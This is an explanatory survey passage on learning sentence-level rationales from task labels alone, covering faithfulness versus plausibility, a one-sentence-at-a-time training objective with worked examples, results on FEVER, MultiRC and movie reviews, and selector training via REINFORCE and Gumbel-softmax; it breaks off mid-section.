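# Sentence-level rationales learned without supervision: how to obtain them and how to test whether the model relied on them

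## What a sentence-level rationale claims about a model

Many language-processing systems read a document and return a label, such as whether a claim is true or a film review is favorable. A rationale is the part of the document that the system returns as the reason for its label. A sentence-level rationale consists of one or more whole sentences. Researchers want rationales because the neural networks that do this work compute the label from millions of numerical weights, and nobody can work out the reason by reading them. A rationale gives a user a line or two to check instead of a whole document. It also helps a developer see whether a wrong label came from using the wrong sentences or misinterpreting the right ones.

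*Why do you think that?* (Glockner, Habernal and Gurevych, 2020) gives an example from FEVER, a fact-checking dataset. A model must decide whether a short biography of the actress Joan Crawford supports or refutes the claim "Joan Crawford has had four marriages". One sentence of the biography reads "Crawford married four times." The next reports three divorces and a last marriage that ended when her husband, Alfred Steele, died. Either sentence is enough to support the claim. The sentences around them, about her withdrawal from public life and her bad relations with her two older children, are irrelevant to it.

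The claim here is the query, the statement that the model judges against the document. In question answering, the query is a question together with one candidate answer. Human annotators marked each of the two marriage sentences as evidence, so the example has two gold rationales, each complete on its own. Suppose a model answers "supported" and displays "Crawford married four times." Most people will assume the model relied on that sentence. Whether it did depends on how the system works and on what "relied on" means.

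### Where the rationale comes from

In a select-then-predict model the rationale comes before the answer. One component, the selector, reads the document and chooses sentences. Another, the predictor, receives only those sentences, along with the query, and produces the answer. The selector's choice takes the form of a mask: a list with a one for every sentence it keeps and a zero for every sentence it drops. For four consecutive sentences of the biography, of which the second is "Crawford married four times", the mask is (0, 1, 0, 0). Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, write the whole model as

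m(x) = m_p( m_s(x) ⊙ x )

where x is the input, m_s the selector, m_p the predictor, and ⊙ the operation that blanks out everything under a zero. They mask single words, but the formula works just as well for sentences. The selector and the predictor need not be separate networks; Glockner and colleagues use the same one for both jobs.

A post hoc explanation is produced after the model has read the whole document. LIME, a widely used method, runs the model on many altered copies of the input and fits a simple model to the outputs. The simple model's weights show which words mattered. Other methods use gradients, which measure how much a small change at each point of the input would change the output. Because the model had access to every sentence, the resulting rationale is an estimate of which sentences affected its output.

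Researchers disagree about how far a select-then-predict design guarantees faithfulness. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark for models that give rationales, treat such models as inherently faithful because we know exactly which text the predictor used. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, warn against assuming that any "inherently interpretable" design is faithful, and want such designs tested in the same way as post hoc methods. They cite the example of attention, the set of weights by which a network mixes information from different words. Researchers had treated these weights as a built-in explanation until several papers in 2019 cast doubt on that use.

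### Why whole sentences

Glockner and colleagues describe the sentence as a compromise between carrying enough meaning and limiting how much each candidate rationale can contain. The word "four" alone supports nothing, but "Crawford married four times" states a fact that a reader can compare with the claim. A paragraph could include the same fact, but it would not show which part the model relied on.

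A sentence-level rationale cannot show which words in the sentence the model used, as Glockner and colleagues acknowledge. Here the claim and the sentence both contain "four", so a network that only matches numbers would answer "supported" without using the word "married". Cutting sentences out of a document also removes context. The longer marriage sentence begins with "Her", and a reader cannot tell from the sentence alone who she is. Glockner and colleagues therefore recommend displaying the chosen sentence in its place in the document.

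### What "relied on" can mean

In their paper on social attribution, Jacovi and Goldberg list eight claims that someone might read into a marked passage, some of which are incompatible. Judging a sentence-level rationale requires separating three claims, because one can be true of a model while another is false.

One claim is that the predictor received only the selected sentence. Anyone with the code can check this by keeping that sentence fixed, rewriting the rest of the biography, and confirming that the predictor's output stays exactly the same. A select-then-predict model passes this test by construction, provided that its predictor gets only the text of the sentence. If the predictor instead gets a network's internal representation of the sentence, computed from the whole document, then information from the other sentences has leaked in. DeYoung and colleagues suspect that this kind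 of mixing is why attention weights mislead.

A stronger claim is that the output depends on the sentence's content. A predictor can receive one sentence and ignore it. Earlier work that Glockner and colleagues draw on found phrases in FEVER claims that correlate strongly with one verdict, so a model could learn to answer from the claim alone. Changing the sentence tests for this. If the model relies on the sentence, replacing it with "Crawford married twice" should change the answer to "refuted".

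The remaining claim is that the choice of sentences does not itself reveal the answer. A selector reads the whole document, so it could work out the answer and pass it to the predictor through which sentences it picks. This failure is called label encoding, and the wiring check would not catch it. To test for it, one can try to predict the model's answers from its masks alone, without the text.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

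Jacovi and Goldberg define faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's actual reasoning process, and plausibility as how convincing the explanation is to people. An invented film review in their paper on social attribution shows that an explanation can have one without the other: "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." A model wrongly labels the review negative because it has come to associate the word "Iran" with negative reviews. Replacing "Iran" with "Hawaii" turns the label positive. If the system gives "disappointed" as its rationale, people will find it convincing but be misled about the model. The faithful rationale is "Iran", which would persuade hardly anyone that the reviewer disliked the film.

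A plausible but unfaithful rationale can do harm. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who reads a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and believes the explanation describes how the model reached its forecast. Asking people to rate explanations will not expose the problem, because they can't see how the model reasons. If they could, they would not need an explanation. Measuring whether users make better decisions will not expose it either. A system could highlight random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with these highlights because they show when the model is wrong, even though they have nothing to do with the model's computation.

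The separation also appears in measurements. DeYoung and colleagues trained one classifier per dataset and used several methods to score the words of its input. They then checked how well each method's scores agreed with human annotators, and how far the classifier's confidence fell when they deleted the top-scoring words (comprehensiveness). On film reviews, attention weights agreed with people better than LIME did, at 0.417 against 0.280 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Yet deleting LIME's top-scoring words lowered the classifier's confidence more, by 0.187 against 0.129. The same reversal appeared on MultiRC, a reading-comprehension dataset. On FEVER, LIME scored higher on both measures, so the two properties can also occur together.

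Jacovi and Goldberg propose treating faithfulness as a matter of degree. Every explanation simplifies, so it will always fail on some input, and users need to know how faithful it is for a given model, task and kind of text. In *Towards Transparent AI*, Palikhe, Wang and colleagues (2025) still use the same two criteria to assess explanations of large language models, and they hold that the size and complexity of these models worsen the tension between the criteria.

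### Scoring a rationale against human annotation

The usual scores compare the selected sentences, S, with a gold rationale, G:

- Precision is |S ∩ G| / |S|, the share of the selected sentences that are in the gold rationale.
- Recall is |S ∩ G| / |G|, the share of the gold rationale that the model selected.
- F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is high only when both are.

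Where a document has several gold rationales, Glockner and colleagues score the model's selection against the one that gives the highest F1. A model that selects only "Crawford married four times" then gets a precision, recall and F1 of 1. A model that selects that sentence plus the one about her children gets a precision of one half, a recall of 1 and an F1 of two thirds. If both marriage sentences were combined into a single gold set, the first model's recall would drop to one half, even though either sentence is enough to prove the claim. Glockner and colleagues also report a joint score, which counts a prediction only if the label is right and the selection includes every sentence of one gold rationale.

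DeYoung and colleagues work with tokens, which are words and punctuation marks. Their intersection-over-union is the number of tokens that the selected and gold passages share, divided by the number that appear in either. A selected passage counts as a match if this ratio is above 0.5, and they compute an F1 from the matches. If the gold passage is "Crawford married four times.", which has five tokens including the full stop, selecting "married four times" is a match (3/5) but selecting "four times" is not (2/5). For models that select whole sentences, counting sentences is better, since token counts give long sentences more weight than short ones.

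All of these scores measure plausibility, because the gold rationale records what people found convincing. If a model reaches a wrong answer from an irrelevant sentence, that sentence is its faithful rationale, but its overlap with the gold rationale is zero. Gold rationales can also miss valid evidence. In *FEVER*, Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018) gave 1% of their claims to expert annotators and told them to search Wikipedia for every usable sentence. Measured against what the experts found, the regular annotators' evidence had a precision of 95.42% but a recall of only 72.36%. For the claim "Akshay Kumar is an actor", an expert added 34 sentences, most of them film credits. A model that chose only one of those sentences would score zero against the regular annotators' rationale, even though the sentence supports the claim.

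### Three datasets

ERASER puts seven datasets with human rationales into a common format. Glockner and colleagues use the three whose documents have many sentences but still fit into memory whole. The last column of the table gives the minimum number of sentences in a complete gold rationale.

| Dataset | What the model decides | Training examples | Mean sentences per document | Sentences needed |
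|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | Does the document support or refute the claim? | 97,957 | 12.1 | One for 96,702 claims |
| MultiRC | Is this candidate answer true or false? | 24,029 | 14.9 | Two for 17,345 examples, three for 5,134, four or more for 1,550 |
| Movies | Is the review positive or negative? | 1,600 | 36.8 | One for 1,597 reviews |

ERASER's version of FEVER is easier than the original in one respect, because fewer of its claims require combining several sentences. For the original, Thorne and colleagues had annotators write claims from Wikipedia sentences and alter them, for instance by negating them or swapping a name, and had other annotators judge the results. Of the 185,445 claims, 16.82% require several sentences. DeYoung and colleagues removed every claim with support in more than one document, as well as the label for claims that cannot be settled from Wikipedia. In their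 version, just over 1% of claims require several sentences.

MultiRC questions, by contrast, are meant to need more than one sentence. Khashabi, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2018), in *Looking Beyond the Surface*, showed crowd workers each question with one of its evidence sentences at a time, and discarded the question if a majority thought one of the sentences was enough on its own. One of the remaining questions is what we see when we see lightning, with "The discharge of electrons" as a candidate answer. The document mentions the discharge of electrons in one sentence and connects it with lightning only in the next. The gold rationale is assigned to the question, so true and false candidate answers have the same gold sentences.

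The Movies rationales were originally phrases. In *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007) asked annotators to mark words that gave a reason to see or avoid a film, but told them not to hunt for every instance. The main annotator marked 8.55 phrases per review on average. Glockner and colleagues then mapped the phrases to the sentences that contain them. The "one" in the table therefore means that an annotator accepted a single phrase as evidence. It does not mean that one sentence determines the verdict, since most reviews mix praise with complaint.

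Few datasets include rationales, because people have to mark them by hand, whereas answers can often be taken from existing data. In Movies, for example, the verdicts come from the reviewers' own ratings. Zaidan and colleagues found that three of four annotators took roughly twice as long to give a verdict and mark the rationales as to give the verdict alone, and the fourth took more than four times as long. Specialist texts cost more to annotate. DeYoung and colleagues hired medical professionals to annotate reports of clinical trials, which took 31 minutes and cost about $13 per document.

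Training on task labels alone avoids this expense. Glockner and colleagues believe that it also yields more trustworthy rationales, because the model is then rewarded for choosing a sentence only if the sentence helps with the task. A selector trained to imitate annotators is rewarded for choosing "disappointed" even when the prediction relied on "Iran". Papers often call the setting "unsupervised", although the model still learns from correct answers. Thayaparan, Valentino and Freitas (2020), in *A Survey on Explainability in Machine Reading Comprehension*, prefer "distantly supervised". They treat the explanation as a latent variable, which is absent from the training data and which the model has to infer from pairs of problems and solutions.

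## Training a model to answer from one sentence at a time

A model trained only on task labels isn't told directly which sentences matter. Glockner and colleagues therefore have the model answer the query separately from each sentence in the document. Training raises the scores of sentences that lead to the right answer, and the highest-scoring sentence becomes the rationale, so the method doesn't need a separately trained selector.

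### The steps of the method

The network is BERT, a pretrained language model with about 110 million weights. A final layer turns its output into one logit per label. A logit can be any number, and a higher one means a stronger prediction for that label. The procedure for each training example is as follows.

1. Split the document into sentences s₁, …, sₙ.
2. Pair the query q with each sentence. Add one more candidate, the query with no sentence at all.
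3. Run BERT on each pair alone. Candidate i gets a logit zᵢⱼ for each label j.
4. Compute a loss for each candidate from the correct label y: lᵢ = −log( exp(zᵢᵧ) / Σⱼ exp(zᵢⱼ) ). The fraction is the probability that the network gives to the correct label, so the loss is near zero when that probability is near one.
5. Take the candidate's largest logit as its confidence: cᵢ = maxⱼ zᵢⱼ.
6. Turn the confidences into weights with a softmax, which makes them positive and makes them sum to one: wᵢ = exp(cᵢ/τ) / Σₖ exp(cₖ/τ).
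7. Adjust the network to reduce the weighted sum of losses, L = Σᵢ wᵢlᵢ.

The query-only candidate is included because a network can sometimes guess the answer without the document. Without this candidate, the model would have to attribute such a guess to one of the sentences. The developer sets the constant τ, the temperature. A low temperature concentrates the weight on the most confident candidate, and a high one spreads it out.

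To make a prediction, the model takes the candidate with the highest confidence. It returns that candidate's sentence as the rationale and that candidate's top label as the answer.

### A worked example

In this example, the document has two sentences, the task has two labels, and the temperature is 1. In each pair of logits, the one for the correct label comes first.

| Candidate | Logits | Confidence | Weight | Loss | Weight × loss |
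|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query only | 0.2, 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.052 | 0.644 | 0.0334 |
| Sentence 1 | 3.0, −1.0 | 3.0 | 0.854 | 0.018 | 0.0155 |
| Sentence 2 | 0.5, 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.095 | 0.854 | 0.0808 |

For sentence 1, the weight is e^3.0 / (e^0.2 + e^3.0 + e^0.8) = 20.09 / 23.53 = 0.854. The network gives the correct label a probability of 0.982 from this sentence, and −log 0.982 = 0.018. The last column sums to about 0.130, which is the loss for the whole document.

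Sentence 2 contributes most of that total despite its small weight, because it points to the wrong label. Training can reduce its contribution by changing its logits so that the correct label wins, or by lowering its confidence. If the losses stay fixed, the effect of a small change in one confidence is

∂L/∂cᵢ = wᵢ(lᵢ − L)/τ

The sign depends on whether the candidate's loss is above or below the weighted average. Training therefore raises the confidence of sentence 1, whose loss of 0.018 is below the average of 0.130, and lowers the confidence of the other two. The model learns to prefer sentence 1 even though nobody has marked it as evidence.

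At a temperature of 0.5, the weight of sentence 1 would be 0.984, so the other candidates would have almost no influence on training. At a temperature of 2, the weight would be 0.633.

### Why the confidences need normalizing

A simpler objective would multiply each confidence by its loss and add up the products, which gives 0.87 in the example. But the network could then lower the total without learning anything, for example by subtracting 10 from all six logits. The probabilities in step 4 depend only on the difference between a candidate's logits, so the three losses would stay the same. The confidences would become −9.8, −7.0 and −9.2, and the total would drop to −14.3. Subtracting 100 would lower it further, and the total has no lower bound.

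The softmax in step 6 closes this loophole. Subtracting the same amount from every confidence leaves the weights unchanged, and a weighted average of losses cannot be negative. Since the weights must sum to one, the network also can't give every candidate zero weight. It minimizes the average by putting the weight on the candidates with the lowest losses.

Normalizing across candidates also makes their scores comparable. *Simple and Effective Multi-Paragraph Reading Comprehension* (Clark and Gardner, 2017) addresses the same problem in systems that read several paragraphs separately and return the most confident answer. If training normalizes scores only within each paragraph, one paragraph's scores can all be higher than another's even when its answers are no better. When asked how many tree species are in the rainforest, one such model was more confident in "1,160,000", an area in square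 miles from another paragraph, than in the correct "1,100". Clark and Gardner therefore computed the softmax over all the paragraphs together during training, while the network still read each one alone. Glockner and colleagues applied this work's idea of confidence scores to sentences.

### What the design guarantees

The softmax preserves the order of the confidences, and each confidence is a maximum over labels. So the largest logit over all candidates and labels determines both the answer and the rationale. In the example, this logit is 3.0, for sentence 1 and the correct label.

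Deleting an unselected sentence never changes the answer, because each logit depends only on the query and its own sentence. If sentence 2 is deleted, sentence 1's logit of 3.0 is still the largest. If the selected sentence is deleted, the largest remaining logit determines the answer, which may or may not change. Without sentence 1, the largest logit is 0.8, for the wrong label in sentence 2, so the answer changes. In the Joan Crawford biography, removing "Crawford married four times" leaves another sentence that lists four marriages, and the model may well give the same answer from that one. Inserting text changes the answer only if a single inserted sentence has a logit larger than all the existing ones.

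These guarantees depend on the model reading each sentence in isolation. In *Extractive Fact Decomposition for Interpretable Natural Language Inference in one Forward Pass*, Popovič and Färber (2025) also trace each positive or negative verdict to specific pieces of a passage, but their network reads the whole passage before it classifies the pieces. Deleting a piece to which the verdict was not traced could therefore still change the verdict.

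The design also prevents the model from combining evidence across sentences. It predicts a label supported by one sentence with a logit of 3.0 over a label supported by twenty sentences with logits of 2.9. How much this matters depends on the documents.

### Results with and without gold rationales

Glockner and colleagues compared their model with an ordinary BERT that reads the full document. They also trained a version with gold rationales. The figures are percentages, averaged over three training runs.

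| | FEVER | MultiRC | Movies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, always giving the most common label | 49.6 | 57.2 | 50.0 |
| Accuracy, BERT on the full document | 90.2 | 67.7 | 90.1 |
| Accuracy, one sentence, task labels only | 90.1 | 66.8 | 60.6 |
| Accuracy, one sentence, with gold rationales | 90.7 | 69.1 | 85.8 |
| Rationale F1, task labels only | 79.7 | 21.4 | 40.4 |
| Rationale F1, with gold rationales | 91.9 | 46.1 | 72.6 |

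On FEVER, restricting the model to one sentence barely reduces its accuracy. It chose the right label and a complete gold rationale for 72.2% of claims. For about another 18%, it chose the right label but not a complete gold rationale, though some of the sentences it selected may be valid evidence that the annotators missed. The model, trained only on labels, was also more accurate than the ERASER benchmark's pipeline, which picks one sentence with a selector trained on gold rationales and scored 87.8 on FEVER and 65.0 on MultiRC. The pipeline's rationales matched the annotators' more closely than the model's did, with an F1 of 88.0 on FEVER.

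Later label-only work has improved only modestly on the FEVER figures. *HOP, UNION, GENERATE* (Zhao, Chiu and colleagues, 2023) scores whole sets of sentences and generates the answer with a second network. Its rationale F1 on FEVER was 81.5 with small networks and 84.1 with large ones. The gain on MultiRC was much greater, to 48.4 and 55.6, but compared with Glockner and colleagues' method, it took 26 times as long to train there and 10 times as long to make predictions.

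The accuracy on MultiRC is odd because its questions are supposed to need at least two sentences, yet a model that reads one sentence at a time came within a point of full-document BERT. *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning* (Min, Wallace and colleagues, 2019) reports a similar result on HotpotQA, whose questions are meant to require two paragraphs out of ten. A model that scored each paragraph alone reached an F1 of 67.1, close to the best systems of the time.

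One HotpotQA question asks for the former name of the animal that a certain nature reserve protects. The reader is meant to find the animal in one paragraph and its old name in another, but only one of the ten paragraphs describes an animal, so a reader can go straight to it. Min and colleagues examined 100 questions that link two paragraphs in this way and judged that only 27 needed both. People who saw all the paragraphs except one of the two relevant ones scored 82.1, against 87.4 with all ten. A correct answer from one piece of text therefore doesn't show that the text contains enough evidence, since it may contain just enough to guess from.

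On MultiRC, a single sentence can cover at most half of a two-sentence gold rationale, so even a perfect choice gets a rationale F1 of only 66.7. Most of the gap between that ceiling and the actual score of 21.4 has other causes, and a large part of it comes from one training run.

### A run that selected no gold sentences

The table gives the results of the three MultiRC runs, which differed only in their random seed, the number that determines the random choices made in training. "Answer F1" is the average of the F1 scores for the two labels. Always giving the more common label would score 36.3.

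| Run | Answer F1 | Accuracy | Rationale precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69.4 | 69.9 | 53.1 |
| 2 | 60.9 | 61.3 | 0.0 |
| 3 | 65.5 | 69.0 | 50.7 |

Run 2 answered much better than the trivial baseline while selecting almost no gold sentences. Glockner and colleagues attribute this to an unlucky start, after which the model settled too quickly on arbitrary features. This can happen easily because the objective multiplies the effect of each candidate's loss on the network by that candidate's weight. A candidate that does well early therefore gets most of the training and then does even better.

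The paper does not report what run 2 selected instead, but the run's precision of 0.0 suggests that it almost always chose the query-only candidate. MultiRC documents average about 15 sentences, at least two of which are gold, so choosing sentences at random would be right at least about 13% of the time.

Its answer score fits this explanation. Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2021), in *Diagnostics-Guided Explanation Generation*, gave a trained model only the questions and candidate answers from MultiRC, without the documents, and it still scored 59.4. Zhao and colleagues illustrate how that can happen with a question about what a judge told a Mr. Thorndike about the law, where common sense alone favors "The law is not vindictive" over "It was unjust".

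If run 2 did choose the query-only candidate, its rationales were useless to a reader but faithful, because they correctly showed that the model had not used the document. This would not have been apparent from its accuracy alone. Counting how often a trained model selects the query-only candidate is an easy check for this failure and requires no gold rationales.

None of the three runs scored close to the average of 21.4. Averaged over the other two runs, without run 2, the label-only rationale F1 on MultiRC is about 32 and accuracy is about 69.5, slightly above that of full-document BERT. Someone who trains a single model could get a result like run 2 or like the other two, so results for this method should list every run.

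### Why the method fails on film reviews

On Movies, the label-only model did only ten points better than guessing. It correctly classified 93% of the negative validation reviews but only 32% of the positive ones, although the training data contained equal numbers of each.

Glockner and colleagues attribute the failure mainly to how people write reviews. In one negative review, the critic praises the scenes between the two leads, both actors' talent and a subplot about a father for four sentences, then writes that the film "ultimately fails". A person who read only one of those four sentences would call the review positive, because it gives no sign that the critic's complaints outweigh the praise. The model can't weigh the praise against the complaints either, because it bases its prediction on whichever sentence has the largest logit.

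Training makes this worse because the review's label is negative, so each sentence of praise produces a large loss if the network correctly classifies it as positive. The network can reduce the loss by learning to classify praise as negative or to give it low confidence. Either change hurts its performance on positive reviews, where praise is the evidence. FEVER and MultiRC do not create this conflict. According to Glockner and colleagues, documents in these datasets contain evidence for only one side, and the other sentences are irrelevant. Lowering the confidence of an irrelevant sentence does no harm.

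Two of the model's mistakes illustrate the problem. For a favorable review of *Primary Colors*, it selected "so really it's scary", a fragment that the sentence splitter had cut from the end of the review's closing remark, and answered "negative". For a favorable review of *Buffalo '66*, it selected a sentence of praise and still answered "negative", as one would expect from a network that had learned to discount praise.

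The small training set and long documents probably contributed, but they can't be the main cause, because the same model reached 85.8 on the same reviews when trained with gold rationales. One sentence is often enough to tell whether a review is favorable, if the model can find the right one.

Methods whose predictor reads several selected passages together avoid much of the difficulty. *Towards Faithful Explanations* (2024) lists five such methods that learn from labels alone, with task scores between 84.0 and 89.1 on Movies. *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (2025) reports that a few telling words scattered through the input are often enough for a model to recognize the label. A predictor that reads only a one-sentence rationale cannot combine such words from across a review.

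Another approach is to keep the sentences apart but change how the model combines its judgments. Stacey, Minervini and colleagues (2023), in *Atomic Inference for NLI with Generated Facts as Atoms*, work on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a passage implies a statement, contradicts it or does neither. Their model judges the statement against each sentence alone, and fixed rules produce the final label:

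- If any sentence contradicts the statement, the answer is "contradiction".
- Otherwise, if any sentence implies it, the answer is "entailment".
- If no sentence does either, the answer is "neutral".

Irrelevant sentences now have their own label, so the network no longer has to give them one of the other labels with low confidence. Trained with only passage-level labels, this version scored 59.1% on Adversarial NLI, a deliberately difficult dataset, compared with 58.5% for the same network reading whole passages. When Stacey and colleagues trained the network on whole passages and then applied it sentence by sentence, it scored 57.7%, so training on separate sentences helped. On two of three other datasets, the sentence-trained model scored within 1.3 points of the whole-passage network, but on the third it scored almost six points lower.

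The rules would not make the method work on film reviews, because one complaint does not make a review negative the way one contradicting sentence can settle a factual question.

### What gold rationales change

To use gold rationales, Glockner and colleagues add a second loss that trains each candidate's confidence to predict whether annotators marked that sentence. For a gold sentence, they replace the largest logit with the correct label's logit. If sentence 2 in the worked example were gold, the second loss would use 0.5 instead of 0.8. Training would then raise the correct label's score, even though the wrong label currently scores higher.

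The extra supervision brings the model's choice of sentences closer to the annotators' and makes it more stable. On FEVER, the standard deviation of rationale F1 across runs falls from 4.3 points to 0.1. The supervised model also does better on FEVER when training data is scarce. With plenty of data, the best runs with and without the extra supervision give the same label for 93.8% of claims, and in 86% of those cases they choose the same sentence.

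The second loss improves the scores, but it can lead a model to select a sentence that its answer does not depend on, so Glockner and colleagues trust the label-only rationales more.

MultiRC provides some evidence that this happens. The table shows how often the best run of each version selected a gold sentence when its answer was correct.

| Correct answer | Task labels only | With gold rationales |
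|---|---|---|
| True | 79.4% | 86.5% |
| False | 36.2% | 80.3% |

Training with gold rationales greatly changed which sentences the model selected for "false" answers, but its best accuracy stayed about the same. Glockner and colleagues then removed the gold sentences from the documents and tested a full-document BERT. It still recognized 81.8% of the false candidate answers, but only 28.4% of the true ones. A model seems to need only the absence of support to answer "false", so the gold sentence that a supervised model displays with that answer is often one it did not need.

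Results from a variant that can select two sentences support the same conclusion for "true" answers. Glockner and colleagues examined cases where the model trained with gold supervision selected the label-only model's sentence plus a second one. When the supervised model answered "true", the label-only model's sentence alone gave the same answer 96.8% of the time.

The supervised model still computes its answer from the sentence it displays, so the design's guarantee holds, but a reader can no longer assume that the model picked the sentence because it was useful. Label-only training has a related weakness. If "false" means that no sentence supports the candidate answer, the displayed sentence is only the one with the highest "false" logit. The model answered "false" because no "true" logit in the document was higher, and a single sentence cannot show that.

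### Memory and missing context

The weights in step 6 depend on every confidence, so training has to hold all of a document's candidates in memory at once. An average FEVER document requires 13 BERT runs, including the query-only one, and an average film review requires about 38. Longer documents soon become impractical, and so does running BERT on combinations of sentences, since a document of 15 sentences has 105 pairs. Prediction needs less memory because a system can process the sentences one at a time and keep only the largest logit so far.

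The loss of context is harder to fix, because leaving out the rest of the document makes the rationale faithful. The network cannot determine who "Her" refers to in the Crawford sentence about marriages. If the same sentence followed a paragraph about another actress, it would get the same logits for the claim about Crawford. Glockner and colleagues did not find this a serious problem on their three datasets, but they warn that an attacker could exploit it.

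Many sentences depend on their context. Choi, Palomaki and colleagues (2021), in *Decontextualization*, asked annotators whether sentences from Wikipedia made sense alone. About 30% did. Another 60% or more could stand alone after small edits, such as replacing a pronoun with a name, and the annotators judged roughly 10% impossible to fix this way. The sample left out plot summaries, which are often impossible to fix, and a pilot study found news and literary text considerably harder than Wikipedia. Context dependence should therefore be a bigger problem in MultiRC, which includes stories and news articles, than in FEVER.

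One remedy is to rewrite each sentence before the model reads it. Choi and colleagues trained networks to do this, turning "Their best result thus far" into "The Croatia national football team's best result thus far in the FIFA World Cup". Stacey and colleagues go further and have a language model turn each passage into a list of short facts, which usually name their subject. Training on these facts, and generating extra facts for each test statement, raised the model's accuracy on Adversarial NLI from 59.1% to 60.7%. Rewriting weakens the link between the rationale and the document, because the rewriting model has read the surrounding text and any mistake it makes becomes part of the evidence. Popovič and Färber raise this objection to generated facts, which can contain inventions that are hard to trace to the source.

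The network can instead read the whole document, but then it no longer processes each sentence in isolation. Atanasova and colleagues did this with BERT on the same three datasets. Trained with gold rationales, their model reached a rationale F1 of 78.3 on MultiRC, compared with 46.1 for the one-sentence model. Part of the gain comes from being able to select any number of sentences, and they credit the surrounding context too. Accuracy on MultiRC also rose, to 71.4.

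Without gold rationales, neither joint reading nor reading one sentence at a time scores higher on all three datasets. On FEVER, the rationale F1 of Atanasova and colleagues' basic model, which reads sentences jointly, fell from 93.9 to 56.1, well below the 79.7 that Glockner and colleagues got from isolated sentences. Atanasova and colleagues suspect that joint reading caused the drop, because once every sentence's vector contains information from the others, all the sentences look about equally important and the task labels give the model little reason to prefer one. On MultiRC and Movies, however, their model's label-only scores of 34.8 and 50.0 were higher than those of the one-sentence model. Isolation helps a model learn from labels alone when a single sentence settles the question, as on FEVER, but not when the evidence is spread out.

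## Training a selector and a predictor with only task labels

To weigh praise against complaints or connect two facts, a model has to read several sentences together rather than one at a time. Something then has to choose which sentences it reads. Trying every selection is rarely practical, because a MultiRC document of 15 sentences has 32,768 possible selections and a film review of 37 sentences has about 137 billion. The usual solution is to train a selector network alongside the predictor, using only the task labels.

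### Sampling a mask

Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, set out the design that most later work modifies. They used beer reviews whose writers had given separate star ratings for appearance, smell and palate (how the beer feels in the mouth). The selector reads a review and gives each word a probability of being kept. A random draw from these probabilities produces a mask, and the predictor estimates the rating from the kept words alone. Training reduces the average of this cost:

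cost(z) = (predicted rating − true rating)² + λ₁ Σ zₜ + λ₂ Σ |zₜ − zₜ₋₁|

Here zₜ is the mask's value for word t. The second term adds a penalty for every kept word. The third adds a penalty for every switch between keeping and dropping, which favors phrases over scattered words. The developer sets λ₁ and λ₂. In a review that gives a beer five stars for its look, the selector should ideally keep a phrase such as "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color" and little else.

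Annotators had marked which aspect each sentence covers in 994 of the reviews. When the model predicted appearance, 96.3% of the words it kept were in sentences about appearance, compared with 80.6% for a model based on attention weights. Any word in the right sentence counts as correct, so this measure shows that the selector found the right topic, but not that the kept words justify the rating.

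New papers such as *Breaking Free from MMI* (2025) and *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models* (2025) still start from this design, which pairs a selector network with a predictor network.

### Getting a gradient through a random choice

Networks learn by gradient descent, which computes how the loss would respond to a tiny change in each weight and then moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss. A sampled mask interrupts this calculation. If the selector raises a sentence's probability from 0.60 to 0.61, the mask will usually stay the same, and so will the loss. Occasionally the mask flips and the loss jumps. The slope is therefore zero almost everywhere, and the selector gets no signal about how to adjust its weights.

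Lei and colleagues used a method now usually called REINFORCE. The average cost over all masks does change smoothly with the probabilities, and its gradient is

∇ E[cost(z)] = E[ cost(z) · ∇ log p(z) ]

where p(z) is the probability of drawing mask z. The identity holds because ∇p = p · ∇ log p. Since the right-hand side is itself an average over masks, a few random draws are enough to estimate it.

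The gradient estimate is noisy even for a document with one sentence. Suppose the selector keeps the sentence with probability p = 0.5, and the loss is 0.2 with the sentence and 1.0 without it. The average loss is 0.2p + 1.0(1 − p), which has a slope of −0.8, so raising p reduces it. A draw that keeps the sentence gives a slope estimate of 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, and a draw that drops it gives −1.0/0.5 = −2.0. These average to −0.8, but half of the draws give the positive estimate, which would lower p. The noise is worse with 15 sentences, because a single loss value is used to update all 15 selection probabilities.

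The noise makes results vary between training runs. *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (Jain et al., 2020) reports scores from 0.47 to 0.84 across five random seeds for a version of this model trained to classify single sentences from film reviews.

The alternative is the Gumbel-softmax relaxation, which replaces the yes-or-no draw with a number between 0 and 1:

m = σ( (a + g)/τ ), where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^−u)

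The selector computes a, the log-odds log(p/(1 − p)) of keeping the sentence. The noise g is the difference between two random draws from the Gumbel distribution and does not depend on the network. Rounding m to the nearest whole number gives 1 with probability exactly p, but m changes smoothly with a, so the selector can be trained with ordinary gradients. If p is 0.6 and the noise is 0.5, then m is 0.78 at a temperature τ of 0.7 and 0.9999 at a temperature of 0.1.

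When mask weights can fall between 0 and 1, a sentence with a weight of 0.2 still reaches the predictor, so the predictor can learn from text that the rationale would not display. Lowering the temperature reduces this problem but makes the gradients erratic. A common compromise, the straight-through estimator, gives the predictor the rounded mask and computes gradients as if no rounding had happened. *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables* (Bastings, Aziz and Titov, 2019) instead draws each mask value from a distribution that can produce exact zeros and ones but still lets gradients through.

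### An information budget for sentences

*An Information Bottleneck Approach for Controlling Conciseness in Rationale Extraction* (Paranjape, Joshi and colleagues, 2020) applies Gumbel-softmax masks to whole sentences. A BERT selector reads the document and gives each sentence j a probability θⱼ of being kept. A second BERT predicts the label from the kept sentences and the query, which is never masked.

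They replace the length penalty with one based on the information bottleneck, a principle from information theory. It holds that a good summary Z of an input X should retain as little information about X as possible while still predicting the label Y. Formally, the aim is to minimize I(X, Z) − β I(Z, Y), where the mutual information I measures how much one quantity reveals about another, and β sets the balance. Nobody can compute these quantities directly for text, so Paranjape and colleagues derive a loss that stands in for them:

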